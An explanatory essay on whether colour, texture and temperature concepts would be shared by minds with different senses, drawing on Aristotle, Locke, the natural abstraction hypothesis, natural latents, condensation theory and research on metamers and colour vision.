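# Whether colour, texture, temperature and other sensed properties are concepts that different minds would share

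## What would it mean for different minds to share the concept of red?

Red, sweet, rough and warm are sense-bound properties, meaning that humans pick out each one mainly through a particular sense. Other concepts seem so useful for living in the world that almost any capable mind would arrive at them. "Tree" is a common candidate, and "three" is probably a better one. A concept that many different minds in the same world would come to use is called a convergent concept, and people who study natural or artificial minds disagree about how many human concepts are convergent. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), have suggested that colour, texture and temperature may be exceptions even if most concepts of physical things converge. A person born blind, an alien or a machine may lack the senses through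 which humans form these concepts.

At least four sorts of candidate might have the concept of red. A sighted adult applies the word without effort. A person blind from birth has heard and used it all her life. A bee has colour vision, but over a different range that includes ultraviolet, as the philosopher Brian Keeley notes in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* (2013). A spectrometer measures a surface's reflectance, the share of light the surface reflects at each wavelength. The sighted adult surely has the concept. Whether the others do depends on what we mean by having the concept.

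### Four meanings of "having the concept"

The question might be whether different minds know what red looks like. Imagine a creature whose eyes and brain can produce only one hue, so that it sees the whole world in lighter and darker reds. It knows the sensation of red as well as anybody does. But it has never had to tell red things from other things, because everything it sees is red, and it knows no optics.

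The question might instead be about the sorting concept, the ability to say which things fall under the word. A tomato-packing line could have a device with one light sensor behind a red filter, another behind a green filter, and a buzzer that sounds when the ratio between the two readings passes a set value. A packer with no colour vision at all could use it to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones by ear, as reliably as his colleagues but without the sensation of red. He would not need to know anything about light, and he could not learn from a single boundary between buzz and silence whether orange is more like red or blue.

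That last piece of knowledge is part of the similarity structure, the pattern of which qualities people judge to be closer to which. Orange is nearer to red than to blue, and purple lies somewhere between red and blue. A person born blind can learn this from conversation, but she cannot tell by touch which of two tomatoes is the red one. How much of the structure blind people know is an empirical question, but the distinction requires only that people can learn this sort of thing through conversation.

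Finally, there is the physical quantity that a spectrometer measures. For a ripe tomato, it records a curve that is low through the blue and green wavelengths and then climbs steeply. A physicist from an eyeless species could use a spectrometer to learn everything the curve implies about the tomato's skin and still have none of the rest. The curve doesn't mark where red stops and orange starts. The distance between two curves also doesn't give the distance between two colours, because some physically different lights or surfaces, called metamers, look the same to a given eye. For example, two tomato-coloured paints can have plainly different curves and look identical to a human.

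The bee fits none of these descriptions neatly. It sorts flowers by colour, presumably treats some colours as more alike than others, and may well have sensations. But its colours need not be human colours, and two minds share a concept only if what they have matches. Three of the four meanings allow a test for a match. Two minds share the sorting concept if they would pick out the same surfaces as red from the same pile. They share the similarity structure if they agree on enough questions of the form "is this one closer to that one or to the other?" They share the physical quantity if their measurements agree after converting the units. The sensation has no comparable test, even between two sighted people, because somebody whose red looked the way green looks to everyone else might pass the other three.

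### Aristotle and Locke on the qualities of things

The idea that colour differs from shape in a way that matters here goes back at least to Aristotle. In *De Anima* (J. A. Smith's translation, in the online collection Classics in the History of Psychology), he separates the special objects of a sense from the common ones. A special object is one that no other sense can perceive, such as colour for sight, sound for hearing and flavour for taste, though touch has several. He adds that a sense is never wrong about its special object, or at least never wrong that there is colour or sound there, though it may be wrong about what or where the coloured thing is. The common objects are movement, rest, number, figure and magnitude, which are not special to any one sense. One can both see and feel that a ball is round, for example. Aristotle later asks why animals have more than one sense, and imagines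 a perceiver that has only sight and sees only white. He thinks colour and size would tend to blur together for this perceiver because they would always occur together. We notice that magnitude is distinct from colour because we find it in the objects of several senses. This can be read as an early argument about convergence, although Aristotle did not mean it as one. On this reading, minds with different senses can still share the concept of shape because more than one sense perceives it, but a mind without sight lacks the only sense that perceives colour.

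John Locke drew a different line, between primary and secondary qualities, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, book II, chapter 8). Primary qualities are the ones a body keeps whatever happens to it: solidity, extension, figure, motion or rest, and number. He argues that if you keep dividing a grain of wheat until the parts are too small to see, each part must still have some size and shape and be able to move. Colours, sounds and tastes are secondary qualities. In the object they are only powers to produce sensations in us, which it has because of the size, shape and motion of its minute parts. Porphyry, a red and white stone, produces no idea of colour in the dark, though nobody supposes that the stone itself has changed. Locke therefore holds that the idea of a shape resembles something in the body, while the idea of red does not. Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*,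 calls these ten or so pages the most influential discussion of the distinction in the history of philosophy. He also recalls J. L. Mackie's 1976 remark that philosophers widely believed Locke was wrong about the distinction, whatever he had said.

The two lists nearly coincide, but Johnstone, in *Aristotle on the Objects of Perception*, argues that the distinctions behind them differ in substance. On his reading, Aristotle took colours and flavours to be real features of bodies that would exist even if nobody perceived them. They depend on how the hot, the cold, the wet and the dry combine in a material, and they are just as basic as shape and motion. Locke instead explained them entirely by the minute parts of bodies. So a quality can be proper to one sense and still be just as much a part of the world. Solidity is an example from Locke's own list. He put it first among the primary qualities,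 yet he held that we get the idea of it by touch, and Aristotle did not include it among the common sensibles.

The number of human senses that can detect a property is, by itself, weak evidence about whether different minds would share the concept of red. It shows which humans will miss the property if they lose a sense, but not whether a differently built creature could detect it in some way humans can't. Aristotle had little reason to worry about this because, as Keeley points out, he apparently took the five human senses to be the only ones possible for any animal. Locke's account raises the worry more directly. If red is a power to produce a certain sensation in perceivers like us, then a perceiver built differently may get a different sensation from the same stone, and neither would be mistaken.

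### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Whether minds of different builds will nevertheless agree on most things is the subject of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world favours a limited set of summaries which a wide variety of minds will learn and use. Wentworth set it out in three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, everything about the system that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
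- **Human-compatibility.** Those summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and speech.
- **Convergence.** Minds of many different designs learn and use roughly the same summaries.

"Far away" here means any part of the world that the system's details could affect only through a lot of noise. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long exposition and critique of Wentworth's programme, illustrates the reasoning behind the hypothesis with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can't predict the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, because noise washes them out almost at once, but the cat's position and direction of travel have lasting effects. A robot, or an animal with quite different aims, would also find the cat's position and direction worth tracking. Most minds have to predict similar things, and few summaries are good for predicting them,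 so the minds should end up with similar summaries. Wentworth and Lorell have since formalised the idea as the natural latent.

Red is more of a problem for the second part of the claim, about human concepts, than for the first. Suppose the world can be summarised and many kinds of mind use the same summaries, but "red" is not among them. Read strictly, Wentworth's wording of human-compatibility equates the useful summaries with the concepts people have, so red would be a counterexample. On a looser reading, people use many such summaries along with some other concepts, and red would be one of the others. Chan and colleagues explicitly allow that there may be natural abstractions no human uses. Colour raises the possibility of the opposite mismatch, in which every sighted human uses concepts that the world gives other minds little reason to use.

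There is a further claim in their breakdown that colour strains. They take it as part of the hypothesis that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind might track how fast a gear is turning, or how hot it is, but it will not track some arbitrary weighted sum of the two, although there are endlessly many such sums to choose from. They allow for a little blurring at the edges, so long as one abstraction does not shade into the next. Colours do seem to shade into one another. A mind that set the border between red and orange slightly further along than English speakers do would have a concept very close to red and different from it, and it is hard to see what in the paint would make one border right. (Temperature, oddly enough, is one of their two model examples of a natural abstraction, and it is also on Wentworth and Lorell's list of possible exceptions. "Temperature" may mean what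 a thermometer measures in the one case and what skin feels in the other.)

### Convergence by default and on demand

"Would other minds have this concept?" can also be a question about either convergence by default or convergence on demand. Convergence by default means that minds form the concept in the ordinary course of predicting and acting, without aiming to match each other. Convergence on demand means that they can acquire it when they have a reason to, for instance by using instruments or by studying people who already use the concept. Chan and colleagues list two claims that correspond fairly closely to these. The first is that most cognitive systems in fact learn subsets of the same abstractions, and the second is that general-purpose systems, including humans, can in principle learn all of them. They illustrate the second claim with someone who has never seen snow and has no concept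 of it, but who will learn it from very few examples if she travels north.

Even if different minds don't converge on a concept by default, they may still be able to come to share it. Keeley reports that sharks and rays have a magnetic sense, and that turtles and migratory birds perhaps do too. Humans have no magnetic sense that they can consciously use, and for most of their history they had no concept of a magnetic field. They got the concept from compasses and physics.

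A positive answer about convergence on demand settles just as little, because a clever mind can learn nearly anything given a motive. An engineer could learn to track that arbitrary weighted sum of a gear's speed and heat, and an immigrant can learn what counts as a "household good" under a customs code. These feats are evidence about the learner, but they give no reason to think that the world makes the concept a natural one to form, or that anyone would have come up with it unprompted. If a visiting alien could master "red" after a year of studying humans, it could fetch the red cup when asked, but we would have learned very little about whether the natural abstraction hypothesis covers red.

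Snow is also an easier case than red. The traveller could already see and feel, and only needed to encounter snow. A person born blind has been around red things all her life, and more of them will not help her. She needs another route, and the routes open to her depend on what "having the concept" means. A phone that speaks the names of colours would let her sort objects by colour, conversation can teach her that orange is nearer to red than to blue, and a textbook can teach her about reflectance. Philosophers dispute whether any amount of study could give her the sensation, a question made famous by Frank Jackson's colour-deprived scientist Mary and Thomas Nagel's bat.

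## Why might concepts of sensed properties be less widely shared than concepts of objects?

Wentworth and Lorell raised the doubt about "red" in a post on what adjectives mean. They warn that the post is a rough dump of research thoughts, and they call its key premise, that people describe things through features tied to human senses, an "obvious guess". In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth states the hypothesis for most human concepts, not all, so a few exceptions would not refute it. But people describe almost every physical thing by its colour, texture, taste or warmth, and whatever makes "red" an exception might make other words exceptions too.

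### Learning a word from a few examples

The argument starts from how few examples a child usually needs to learn a word. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the theory, uses a calculation to show why this is surprising. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for deciding whether a picture contains a dog has to give a yes or a no for every one of them. A learner with no prior idea of which rule the speaker had in mind would need something like 2^8,000,000 labelled pictures to identify it. People need between one and five. So a child must do nearly all the work of forming the concept "dog" before hearing the word. The child has already noticed a fairly small number of patterns that a word might name, and the examples only show which one is meant.

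This works only if two people have noticed roughly the same patterns, even though they have met different dogs. Wentworth and Lorell want to explain mathematically how that could happen.

All of this evidence comes from humans, though, who share eyes and skin as well as a world. A parent and a child would have the same candidate meaning for "red" whether the world or human eyes made red a good summary, so we can't use the speed of word learning to distinguish between these explanations.

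### The two conditions for a natural latent

A latent is a variable that a mind posits to explain its data, which are called observables. A natural latent accounts for what several observables have in common and can be recovered from only some of them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones onto a second sheet, and gives that sheet to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Anyone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's needs to remember only where the green lines are.

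Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state two conditions. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the observables and Λ for the latent. Mediation means that the observables are independent of one another once you know the latent:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from any one of the observables alone, so that for every i there is a function fᵢ with

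Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ)

Mediation ensures the latent contains everything the observables share, and redundancy ensures it contains nothing else. Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately. For redundancy, the shortfall is the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about the latent, in bits, after seeing Xᵢ. A weaker version of redundancy requires only that you can still recover the latent when any one observable is missing.

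Many sets of data have no natural latent. If you flip a coin of unknown bias three times, the bias mediates between the flips, but one flip gives very little information about the bias, and no other candidate does better. If you flip it a thousand times and treat the first 500 flips as one observable and the last 500 as another, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is a natural latent. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends partly on what we count as an observable.

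### Nouns across objects, adjectives across features

The post on adjectives proposes that nouns and adjectives name natural latents over different sorts of observable. For a noun, the observables are whole objects. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the mai tai, a rum cocktail. Someone who knew all the general facts about mai tais, such as their chemical composition to within the usual variation, would learn almost nothing more about one mai tai by examining another. In principle, a person could learn these facts by closely studying one or a few glasses. Nobody knows them all, but a mind could still discover the category by looking for sets of objects that share such a latent.

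For an adjective, the observables are features of a single object. You can tell a car's colour from any small part of its bodywork, and sequence a tree's genome from almost any small piece of the tree. So the colour is a natural latent across the parts of the car, and the genome is one across the parts of the tree.

This account assumes that the mind has some way of dividing an object into features. Different minds might well agree on dividing it into small regions of space, but Wentworth and Lorell guess that humans also rely heavily on features supplied by particular senses. If you put your hand on different parts of an object, you will usually feel about the same warmth, so temperature is a natural latent over those sensations of heat. When you look at a red object, many small patches of your visual field appear red, and colour is a natural latent over those patches. These concepts work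 well enough for people talking to one another. But a mind that never receives those sensations can't find the same latent in its data, so "red" is presumably a less natural concept for somebody born blind, and even less so for an alien or an AI with entirely different senses.

Whether a concept is named by a noun or an adjective doesn't determine how widely it is shared. A genome, like a colour, is a latent variable over the features of one object, but it doesn't depend on the human senses, so any species with good enough chemistry could find it. If red is less widely shared, the reason is the particular features it summarises. The claim that adjectives converge less than nouns is then a rough generalisation about which features adjectives tend to draw on.

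### One car and two cameras

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bike, which we can tell from any small patch of its picture. Suppose a car is equally likely to be painted red or green, and the two paints are equally light, so only the hue differs. A colour camera reads each patch of the car correctly 95% of the time, and its errors on different patches are independent. One patch that reads red gives odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, that the car is red. Because the errors are independent, the odds multiply, so five patches that all read red give odds of 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, to 1.

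Mediation holds exactly here, because once you know the paint, a misreading on the door gives you no information about the reading on the roof. Redundancy holds only moderately well if each patch is a separate observable, because a single patch leaves about 0.29 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the paint. If we group the patches, as we grouped the coin flips, a group of five leaves about 0.007 bits on average, counting groups in which some patches disagree. The paint is therefore a good approximate natural latent over two such groups.

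A black-and-white camera pointed at the same car would record the same grey, with the same noise, for either paint. Any reading is exactly as likely from a red car as from a green one, so each patch multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds stay even however many patches the camera measures. The full bit of uncertainty remains, so redundancy fails completely. A better program for analysing the images wouldn't help, because they contain no information about which paint the car has. The camera's data could still contain other latents. If cars also varied in lightness, for example, lightness would be a latent in both cameras' data.

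The example depends on the paints being equally light. If every red car were darker than every green one, the black-and-white camera could sort the whole fleet correctly by lightness, and its owner might think it had the concept of red until it labelled a dark green car red.

### What the translation theorem requires

The main result in Wentworth and Lorell's paper is about when one mind's latent must be expressible in terms of another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the world. They agree on some way of splitting some of their data into two observables, X₁ and X₂, and they make the same predictions about them:

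P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Alice and Bob also each have a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent is otherwise unrestricted. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To sketch the proof, suppose Alice's latent is natural. She can work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it belongs to the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob may choose X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁. By the same reasoning it must be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition. If both Alice and Bob have natural latents, each latent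 determines the other.

The theorem also holds approximately. With two observables, the uncertainty left in Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For our colour camera and its two groups of five patches, this bound is about 0.014 bits. So if a second colour camera has the same data and predictions, and its latent fully explains why the two groups agree, that latent must contain the paint's identity, however it is encoded.

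The black-and-white camera doesn't satisfy the assumption about shared observables, because Alice's X₁ and X₂ are readings of hue and Bob has no hue readings to predict. If we restrict X₁ and X₂ to what both cameras receive, the theorem applies again, but it guarantees Alice nothing about the paint, because the paint is no longer a natural latent over those observables.

A missing sense therefore does limited damage. Wentworth and Lorell allow the two agents to have other data on which they differ. Both cameras record the car's position, shape and direction of movement, and the theorem still covers natural latents over those observables. Only latents that need the unshared data lose their guarantee, and two minds might still arrive at matching latents without it. The calculation of the odds, rather than the loss of the guarantee, rules out the paint for the black-and-white camera.

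The shared observables can also be documents rather than patches of paint. Suppose the owner of the black-and-white camera reads the car's registration document and the dealer's invoice. Each gives the colour, so "red or green" is a natural latent over the two documents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats human laws in a similar way. People made the laws up, but police, courts and citizens mostly agree on what they are, so an alien modelling these people would have reason to track the laws too. The camera's owner could learn a good deal about red from such documents, though not the sorting concept.

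### Condensation and its given variables

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a newer theory of concepts, also aims to show when two minds will divide up the same data in the same way. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible, whatever combination of questions comes up. Information common to several answers therefore belongs in its own notebook, and these notebooks of shared information represent concepts.

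*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two words from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. If you store each word whole, at 2 bits per word, answering a question about two of the words takes 4 bits. But those two words contain only 3 bits of information between them, because they share a topic, which you have stored twice. If you instead store the topic once, tagged to all three words, plus one further bit for each word, answering a question about any of the words takes only as many bits as those words contain.

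Eisenstat proved that any two systems of latents that come close enough to this ideal must approximately correspond. *A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Eisenstat's result covers a whole system of concepts, some about many observables and others about few, whereas a natural latent is a single undivided variable.

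Eisenstat's theorem still relies on the assumption that fails for the two cameras, because it compares two systems of latents built on the same given variables, which are the questions that the visitors at the desk might ask. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) distinguishes latents by which observed variables they contribute to, so a concept's identity depends partly on the choice of variables. Kirchner found that this choice matters in practice. He took features from inside language models and measured how efficiently they stored the information in short stretches of text, using the position of each word as a given variable. On the opening words of children's stories, where "once upon a time" often appears in the same place, some methods found shared concepts that saved bits. On random stretches of web text, no method did appreciably better than storing each word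 separately. He concludes that word positions were the wrong variables for such text, not that the text has no shared concepts. He has not yet tested whether two good systems agree, which is the claim that matters most for convergence.

The word "given" may cover more variables than "observable" does. Demski points out that Eisenstat avoided "observable" on purpose. Dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it, and a mind can come to believe in a given variable without observing it. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) adds that two agents need only agree that the given variables exist, not on every question about them. So a person born blind could accept "the hue a colour camera would read here" as a given variable. If she also knew how such readings are related, for instance that patches of the same car nearly always match, she and a sighted person could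 condense the same variables and arrive at corresponding latents.

But she would first have had to hear about hue from somebody else or discover it with an instrument, which would be convergence on demand. Condensation would then explain why her concepts match a sighted person's once she has started using the variable, but not why a mind without eyes would start using it.

No one has yet proven that minds receiving the same pixels would share concepts of ordinary scenes. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers a latent variable that gives the rough shape of a region, which a mind might recover from the observed colour of each point. He sees reasons to think that the colours across many natural scenes will not fit almost perfect condensation, a strict condition from which he can derive clean results about agreement. One reason is that scenes have structure at many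 scales, such as a tree, its branches and their twigs, and information at one scale leaks into the next.

### The same red on an apple and a car

So far, "the colour of this car" has meant a latent over the parts of one car. But the word "red" applies to apples, cars and sunburn, and the definition does not make the redness of an apple the same property as the redness of a car, because they are latents over different observables. Wentworth and Lorell have two unfinished proposals for connecting them.

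One proposal for giving "red" the same meaning for an apple and a car uses a mixture of the two, a composite object that takes all its feature readings from the apple with some probability and from the car otherwise. The aim is to find a latent that is natural over the composite's features and stays natural as the probabilities vary. Wentworth and Lorell report that any such latent must also be natural over the apple by itself and over the car by itself. The latent has a single set of values, so "red" can be defined as one of them and mean the same thing for both objects.

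For "red" to be one value for both apples and cars, red patches on each must give the same spread of readings. If red apples always gave slightly duller readings than red cars, then even after you knew that the composite was red, one dull patch would lead you to expect another, because it would suggest that the readings were coming from an apple. Mediation would fail, and the latent would have to distinguish apple-red from car-red. The readings must also be compared on a common scale. In humans, the eye provides that scale by responding to red apples and red cars in the same way. A spectrometer would provide a different scale, which would separate metamers.

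The other proposal is to look directly for a collection of features, spread over many objects, that all share one latent. If you can recover the same redness variable from a patch of apple skin, a patch of car door and so on, then calling these things red means attributing the same value of that variable to each. This avoids assuming comparable features at the start, but a mind still needs some features from which to recover redness. Wentworth and Lorell are also unsure what to hold fixed in either case. Perhaps the redness of an apple is natural only once you know that it is an apple, or perhaps you find the category "apple" only after setting aside properties such as redness.

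If one of these proposals works, it gives two minds a common colour variable, but that does not by itself give them a common set of colour words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats two latents as the same if they contain the same information, however they represent it. By this standard, a mind that numbered the hues in a scrambled order, with orange next to blue, would still have the same latent as us, even though its similarity structure would be quite different from ours. The latent also doesn't determine the border between red and orange. Bob could translate Alice's border into his own terms, but he might have no reason to draw a border there himself.

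### How much safer are the nouns?

People perceive objects only through their sensed properties, such as a dog's look, sound, smell or feel, so it isn't obvious why nouns should be more widely shared than adjectives. Wentworth and Lorell concede that a mind's senses will sometimes fail to distinguish two natural clusters of objects. But they expect this to be much rarer than the corresponding failure for adjectives, because a mind that confused two such clusters would have to miss a large bundle of information.

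The odds in the car example show why that's plausible. Suppose there are ten independent ways to tell a dog from a cat, such as the face, the bark and the genome, and each gives odds of 19 to 1. A creature that lacks any five of them can still reach odds of about 2.5 million to one with the other five. Each patch of the car also gave odds of 19 to 1, but all five patches depended on sensitivity to hue, so a camera without it lost them all.

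*Natural Latents: The Concepts* relies on much the same point to explain why dogs form a cluster. A cluster depends on which properties you compare, and different choices could give very different clusters. According to the essay, genomes give roughly the same cluster of dogs as faces, fur and barks do, so the exact choice hardly matters. A commenter objected that we know to look at fur and barks only because we already understand dogs. The reply defends circular definitions, since a clustering program can alternate between working out which animals are in the group and working out what the group is like until it settles on one of a small number of answers. But the reply concedes that the choice of properties is a separate problem, which the cluster's stability under different choices has to solve. Whether minds with other senses would share the concept depends entirely on that stability,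 and the examples of it all come from properties that humans thought of comparing.

Concepts of objects are probably more widely shared because objects tend to differ from one another in many ways at once. The number of independent ways to detect a property matters more than whether its name is a noun or an adjective. "Magnetic" is an adjective, but a magnetic object attracts iron, deflects a compass needle and induces a current when it moves through a coil, and a species without our senses could notice any of these. Rubies and sapphires have nouns for names, yet they are the same mineral, corundum, with different trace impurities, and most people recognise rubies by their red colour. A jeweller with only a black-and-white camera would have great trouble telling a ruby from a sapphire of the same lightness.

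This kind of redundancy protects a concept against the loss of one or more senses, but not against the loss of every relevant input. An AI whose only data came from seismographs would not form the concept of a dog or of red.

Mai tais exist only because people like how they taste, but once bartenders have mixed enough of them, the drinks form a cluster of chemically similar things that a creature with no sense of taste could find by analysing them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses minivans and pickup trucks to argue that people can change which clusters exist by building different vehicles, but an observer can't change them by looking at the same vehicles differently. Something similar may be true of red on manufactured objects. If manufacturers paint fire engines and stop signs in a few standard shades because those shades catch the human eye, a creature with a spectrometer could find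 that cluster of shades too. It would have less reason to expect such a cluster among sunsets and autumn leaves.

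## Would a different eye sort surfaces into the same colours?

The colour camera recorded everything the black-and-white camera did, and more. Two eyes with different colour receptors are harder to compare, because each may miss differences that the other detects. If a bee and a human sorted the same petals by colour, the bee might split some of the human's piles and also group petals that the human had put in different piles, so neither sorting would be just a finer version of the other.

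### From a spectrum to three numbers

The light that a surface sends to an eye depends on the illumination as well as on the surface. Let E(λ) be the strength of the light falling on the surface at wavelength λ, and let R(λ) be the surface's reflectance at that wavelength. The surface then sends back light of strength E(λ)R(λ). A colour receptor responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others, and its sensitivity S_i(λ) is the weight that each wavelength has in its response. The response of receptor type i is the weighted total over all wavelengths:

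q_i = ∫ E(λ) R(λ) S_i(λ) dλ

Each receptor type therefore turns a curve into a single number. A weak light at the receptor's best wavelength can produce the same number as a strong light at a wavelength it hardly responds to, and later stages of the visual system can't tell from that number which light it was. Most humans have three types of cone, the receptors behind colour vision, so they get three numbers for each small patch of a scene.

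Metamers are possible because light can vary in more ways than three types of cone can register. In *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) photographed landscapes and buildings through a filter tuned in 10-nanometre steps from 400 to 720, giving 33 measurements for each point. The three types of cone reduce those measurements to three weighted totals, which leaves 30 independent ways to change the measurements without changing any of the totals. For example, suppose a receptor responds half as strongly to green light as to red. If a surface's reflectance rises by 0.1 in the red and falls by 0.2 in the green, the receptor's response stays the same.

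Two surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same to an eye are called metamers for that eye. A receptor with different sensitivity could tell them apart. Two eyes have exactly the same metamers under a given light only if each eye's sensitivity curves can be written as weighted sums of the other's. Eyes of different species will hardly ever meet this condition. Even two people with normal colour vision sometimes disagree about whether two paints match, because their cones differ slightly.

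### Three surfaces and two eyes

Suppose that light comes in only four bands, that the illumination is equally strong in all of them, and that each receptor responds to just one band. One eye has receptors for blue, green and red, roughly like a human's. Another has receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green, roughly like a bee's. Both look at three surfaces:

| Surface | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green | Red | Human-like eye gets | Bee-like eye gets |
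|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) |

The human-like eye can't tell A from B, and the bee-like eye can't tell A from C, but each sees the remaining surface as different. One sorting refines another if it never groups things that the other keeps apart. Neither sorting here refines the other, because each groups a pair that the other separates. An eye with all four receptors would put each surface in its own group, so its sorting would refine both.

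Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't help here, because the eyes share only the blue and green readings, and these are 0.2 and 0.3 for every surface. Any sorting that both eyes could carry out must likewise put all three surfaces in one group, because the human-like eye can't tell A from B and the bee-like eye can't tell A from C.

But the example depends on a convenient choice of surfaces. If every natural surface that was bright in the red and dark in the blue and green were also dark in the ultraviolet, B would not exist. If the amounts of blue, green and ultraviolet a surface reflected always determined how much red it reflected, A and C could not both exist either, and the bee-like eye could work out the red reading it lacks. How far two eyes disagree depends on the surfaces around them as well as on their receptors.

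### How much natural surfaces vary

Natural pigments mostly absorb light over broad bands, so a surface's reflectance at one wavelength is usually close to its reflectance at the next. You can therefore describe a typical reflectance curve with far fewer than 33 numbers. In 1986, the vision scientist Laurence Maloney tested how many are needed, using two large collections of measured reflectances. He found that five to seven were enough, each setting how much of one fixed curve to add to the total. When he weighted errors by how strongly human cones would respond to them, three or four gave an excellent fit.

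The number of curves matters because of what it does to the equations. Suppose that every surface's reflectance is a sum of K fixed curves, so that surfaces differ only in a list of K weights, w. The integral for q_i then reduces to a set of linear equations, q = Mw, in which the matrix M has a row for each receptor type and a column for each curve. With three receptor types and K = 3, an eye can almost always solve these equations for w. A second three-receptor eye, with its own matrix M′, can do so too, and its readings are related to the first eye's by

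q′ = M′M⁻¹q

In such a world the two eyes would have the same metamers, and either eye's readings could be converted exactly into the other's. With K = 6, each eye loses three dimensions of the variation, and different eyes usually lose different ones. Maloney's figures suggest that natural surfaces are closer to K = 6, but that the last few dimensions contribute little to the variation.

Even if one eye's colours could be translated perfectly into the other's, the two eyes could disagree about which colours are similar. Multiplying by M′M⁻¹ generally stretches the space of colours more in some directions than in others. A surface that is closer to tomato than to grass for one eye may therefore be closer to grass for the other, even though both eyes have the same information.

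Foster and colleagues measured how often metamers occur in 50 scenes from the Minho region of Portugal, including woodland, fields, rock and houses. They picked 3,000 random points in each scene and compared every pair, about 4.5 million per scene. For each pair, they calculated whether a standard human observer could tell the two points apart, first under a very blue daylight and then under a yellowish one. Between one in a million and one in ten thousand of all pairs matched in the blue light but differed in the yellow, depending on how big a difference the researchers required. Most pairs didn't match in the blue light, but of those that did, about 1% to 10% differed in the yellow, which the researchers consider enough to mislead someone who identifies materials by colour.

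The figures come from changing the light while keeping the eye the same, but the two kinds of change are partly interchangeable. E and S_i enter the formula only as a product, so changing the light from E to E′ has the same effect on the responses as keeping the light and replacing each sensitivity S_i with S_i × E′/E. The figures therefore also estimate how often an eye whose receptors were all relatively more sensitive to longer wavelengths would distinguish surfaces that match for us. A bee's eye differs from ours far more than that, and much of the difference lies in the ultraviolet, below the 400 nanometres at which the measurements began.

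The same data also limit how many pairs any other eye could distinguish that the human eye cannot. Under the blue light, the human observer failed to distinguish about one pair in 3,800 in scenes of vegetation and one in 2,700 in the others. With a threshold twice as lenient, the observer failed on around one in 500. Another eye, however it is built, can add distinctions only among these pairs, so it could split no more than that share of the total. The share is small even though natural colours crowd together. Nascimento, in *Seeing colors in real scenes*, reports that they fill a much smaller range than theory allows and that the most frequent ones are near white and grey.

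None of this shows that different eyes would agree about what is red. "Red" covers thousands of surfaces that a sighted person can easily tell apart, such as brick and tomato. A creature with other receptors might distinguish brick from tomato as well as we do and see no reason to group them as one colour. We can't learn whether it would group them by counting metamers, because metamers are pairs that look exactly alike.

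### Shepard's argument from daylight

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave a reason to expect more agreement. In *The Perceptual Organization of Colors* (1992), he asked why human colour has three dimensions when reflectances vary in more than three ways. He answered that daylight varies in about three ways. It gets lighter and darker, it shifts between yellow sunlight and blue skylight, and it reddens when the sun is low. An animal that wants to recognise the same fruit at noon and at dusk has to correct for all three, which takes at least three channels. On this view, human colour has the dimensions it does because of how daylight varies on Earth, and other creatures that are active by day have the same reason to acquire them.

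If Shepard is right, this is a case of convergence by default, but only on the number of dimensions. His argument doesn't determine where one colour ends and another begins, or which parts of the spectrum the receptors should respond to. Humans and bees both have three types of receptor, but theirs are tuned to different wavelengths. The number of types also varies among animals that live in sunlight, since most mammals have two types of cone and many birds have four.

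Recent measurements also weaken the premise that changes in the colour of daylight are the main difficulty. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, notes that the colour of daylight stays largely constant for most of the day and shifts strongly only for short periods around dawn and dusk. The way the light falls changes all the time, as shadows move and the sun strikes surfaces at new angles. He compared images of 18 outdoor scenes taken between 1 and 15 minutes apart. Of the pairs of points that matched in the first image, a median of 63% differed detectably in the second. When he simulated a change from very blue to yellowish daylight on the same scenes, the median was 26%. Even an eye that corrected perfectly for the colour of the light would therefore still have to deal with changes in shadow and in the angle of the sun.

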